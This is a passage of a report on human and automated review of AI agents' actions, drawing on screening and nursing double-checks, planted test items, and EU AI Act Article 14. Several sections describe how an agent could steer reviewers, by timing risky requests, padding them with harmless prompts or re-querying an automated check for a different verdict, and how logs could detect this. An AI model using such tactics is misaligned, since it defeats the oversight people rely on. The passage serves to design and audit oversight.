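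Some of the 4.9-point gap may come from differences between centres. First readers also recalled fewer women where second readers couldn't see the first decision, even though first readers had no earlier decision to react to. The pattern still makes sense, because readers clear about 95% of women, so a colleague learns almost nothing from an "all clear" but much more from a recall. If reviewers of AI agents react the same way, a visible refusal will influence a colleague more than a visible approval, which would work against the agent. A team that approves nearly everything might therefore lose little by showing earlier decisions, though nobody seems to have tested this outside screening.

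Results are less encouraging in hospitals, where two nurses often check a high-risk drug before giving it. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a study in which double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, but the original researchers questioned whether the difference was clinically important. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises a later systematic review, which found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in the review had not established whether the second check was independent. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, this matters because a signature records that a second nurse took part, but that nurse may only have confirmed what the first one said.

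A second check might also make the first person less careful. The paper on oncology nurses lists diffusion of responsibility among the objections to double-checking, because each nurse can assume that the other will catch a mistake. The closest experimental evidence about AI agents is Yan's finding that people who had already set permission rules approved more of the out-of-bounds actions they were later asked about. This is only suggestive, because the safeguard was a rule rather than a colleague and the two groups saw different mixes of actions.

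Two reviewers are very effective on paper because their error rates multiply, but this requires independent judgements, which have to be protected in practice. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first verdict and, for important requests, should have evidence that the first didn't rely on. A second reviewer who sees only the same uninformative command as the first mostly adds delay.

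### Fewer decisions

Asking reviewers to approve fewer actions might make them read each request more carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request and shows that sending more actions for approval can make the outcome less safe. A reviewer who gets five requests reads each one, but after three hundred harmless requests is likely to approve a bad one. The model assumes this fatigue and does not test real people, so it can't show how many requests would be best.

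Yan's experiment tested this idea. For the 44 people in a third group, a language model automatically approved 8 of the 18 actions and left the other 10, including all 7 that went too far, for them to review. They approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed all 18 actions. Seeing fewer prompts, with a much higher share of bad ones, did not make people stricter, which suggests that a shorter list doesn't guarantee closer reading. The study took about 11 minutes, too short for anyone to tire much, so it is weak evidence about a full day of prompts.

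Another approach is to ask reviewers about larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agent platforms that let people review a plan before the work starts, edit proposed actions or see a warning when an action is irreversible. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, though partly for reasons of taste. Approving a plan is useful only if something holds the agent to it. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent can stay within its permissions while going beyond the task it was given. Irreversible actions therefore need separate approval even when they appear in an approved plan.

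### Planted test items

Many airports project pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, a technique called threat image projection. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback on their performance that they would otherwise seldom get. Airports also use the results to monitor individual screeners.

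Becker and colleagues tested whether planted items help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with a known target, followed by feedback, the students found more of the real targets with hardly any extra false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planted items raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common, since a final experiment indicated that feedback alone did not explain it.

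The improvement did not extend to targets that were never planted. When every planted item was a T, people got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the planted target, without looking at more of the display. If a company plants only file deletions, its reviewers may therefore get better at noticing file deletions but keep approving password leaks.

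The planted displays were also frequent. In the first experiment, they made up one display in six, which raised the share of displays with targets from 10% to 25%. At that rate, a programmer who sees a hundred prompts a day would get about seventeen fake ones and would not tolerate them. One planted prompt a day would probably do little to increase vigilance, but would still measure it.

### Letting software do the routine checks

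Unlike a human reviewer, an automated check doesn't get bored. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. This steady performance removes most of the advantage an agent could gain from choosing when to issue a command or from preceding it with a run of harmless prompts.

Software can still contradict itself. Yan had a language model classify 20 tools, ten times each, by what they could do. Each of the ten clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones got different action labels on different runs. Yan chose the tools to show this contrast, so five in ten isn't a general error rate. But an agent could still get a different answer in a close case by asking repeatedly, even if no human is involved.

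People and software may also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the human testers blocked only 6 of those. They should have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Having these testers review what the check let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A more careful reviewer might block more, but it would be unwise to count on human approval to catch whatever the software misses.

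A trick that fools an automated check may also work for every customer who uses it, whereas one that works on a tired programmer may fail on the next. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response, reducing the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. OpenAI says that testers misled its own automated reviewer into approving commands, and warns against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

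Reviewers need practice, which automation takes away. Readers in English breast screening must examine at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test. A reviewer who sees only the few requests that software can't settle gets far less experience of normal requests. Sending reviewers a random sample of routine requests, including some planted ones, would preserve some of that experience.

Breast screening offers a precedent for replacing one of two people with software. In a 2008 trial with 28,204 women, summarised in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, one reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06. The reader with software called back more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

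Some proposed systems learn from a user's past approvals which requests to allow in future. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. This kind of automation could therefore make matters worse by turning careless approvals into permanent rules.

### Finding steering in the logs

An organisation has to record the circumstances of each review to find out whether anyone is exploiting them. For each request, a useful log would include when the agent finished the work, when it submitted the request, when the reviewer opened it, where it was in the queue, how many other requests were open and what the reviewer decided.

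The obvious analysis, comparing approval rates under different conditions, needs about as many decisions as an agent would need to learn the same effect, because both have to detect the same difference in the same noisy answers. The breast-screening team, which was also looking for a small difference, calculated that it needed 501,361 women in each group to detect a rise from 7.8 to 8.3 cancers per 1,000 women, before a further allowance for reading the mammograms in batches. The total came to a year's work for 44 centres.

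An organisation can check whether the agent's choices follow a pattern, which is easier than measuring their effect on reviewers. Suppose an agent sends 30% of its routine requests after five o'clock but 50% of its risky ones. By the usual formula for sample size, about 100 requests of each kind would be enough to detect that difference, even if the late hour raises approvals by too little to measure. An agent can avoid detection by steering only slightly, but it then gains less influence over reviewers.

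An agent may have an innocent reason for submitting risky changes late in the day, since such changes are often large and take all day to write. Comparing the time the agent finished the work with the time it submitted it would help, because the size of the change wouldn't explain why an agent that finished at noon waited until six to submit. Software could also hold each request for a random length of time before review. If verdicts still varied with the hour of review, differences between the requests would be a much less likely explanation.

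The organisation can also safely test how reviewers respond to bad commands, which would be dangerous for the agent to do. A company with 50 reviewers could plant one fake command per person per day, half of them early in a session and half late. Within a week it would have 250 results, enough to detect a decline as large as the one among Anthropic's testers. It would also know the right answer every time, which it rarely does with real requests. The airport screener study CASRA describes used planted threats in this way to detect the decline after ten minutes.

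Logs can also show whether reviewers follow the safeguards. In the English trial, the software recorded that 13% of the cases assigned to opposite-order reading were not read as planned. Readers had sometimes overridden the order or used bar codes to pick out individual women. A company that shuffles its queue but never checks whether reviewers follow the new order could miss similar departures.

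### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most coding agents. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

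Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It does not mention the timing, order or number of the decisions they face. Most people in the code-review experiment thought a file's position had not affected them, so awareness alone is a weak defence against such conditions. The general duty to make oversight effective could cover a badly designed queue, but the article isn't explicit about this.

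Article 14 does not apply yet. Under an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in 2026, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.
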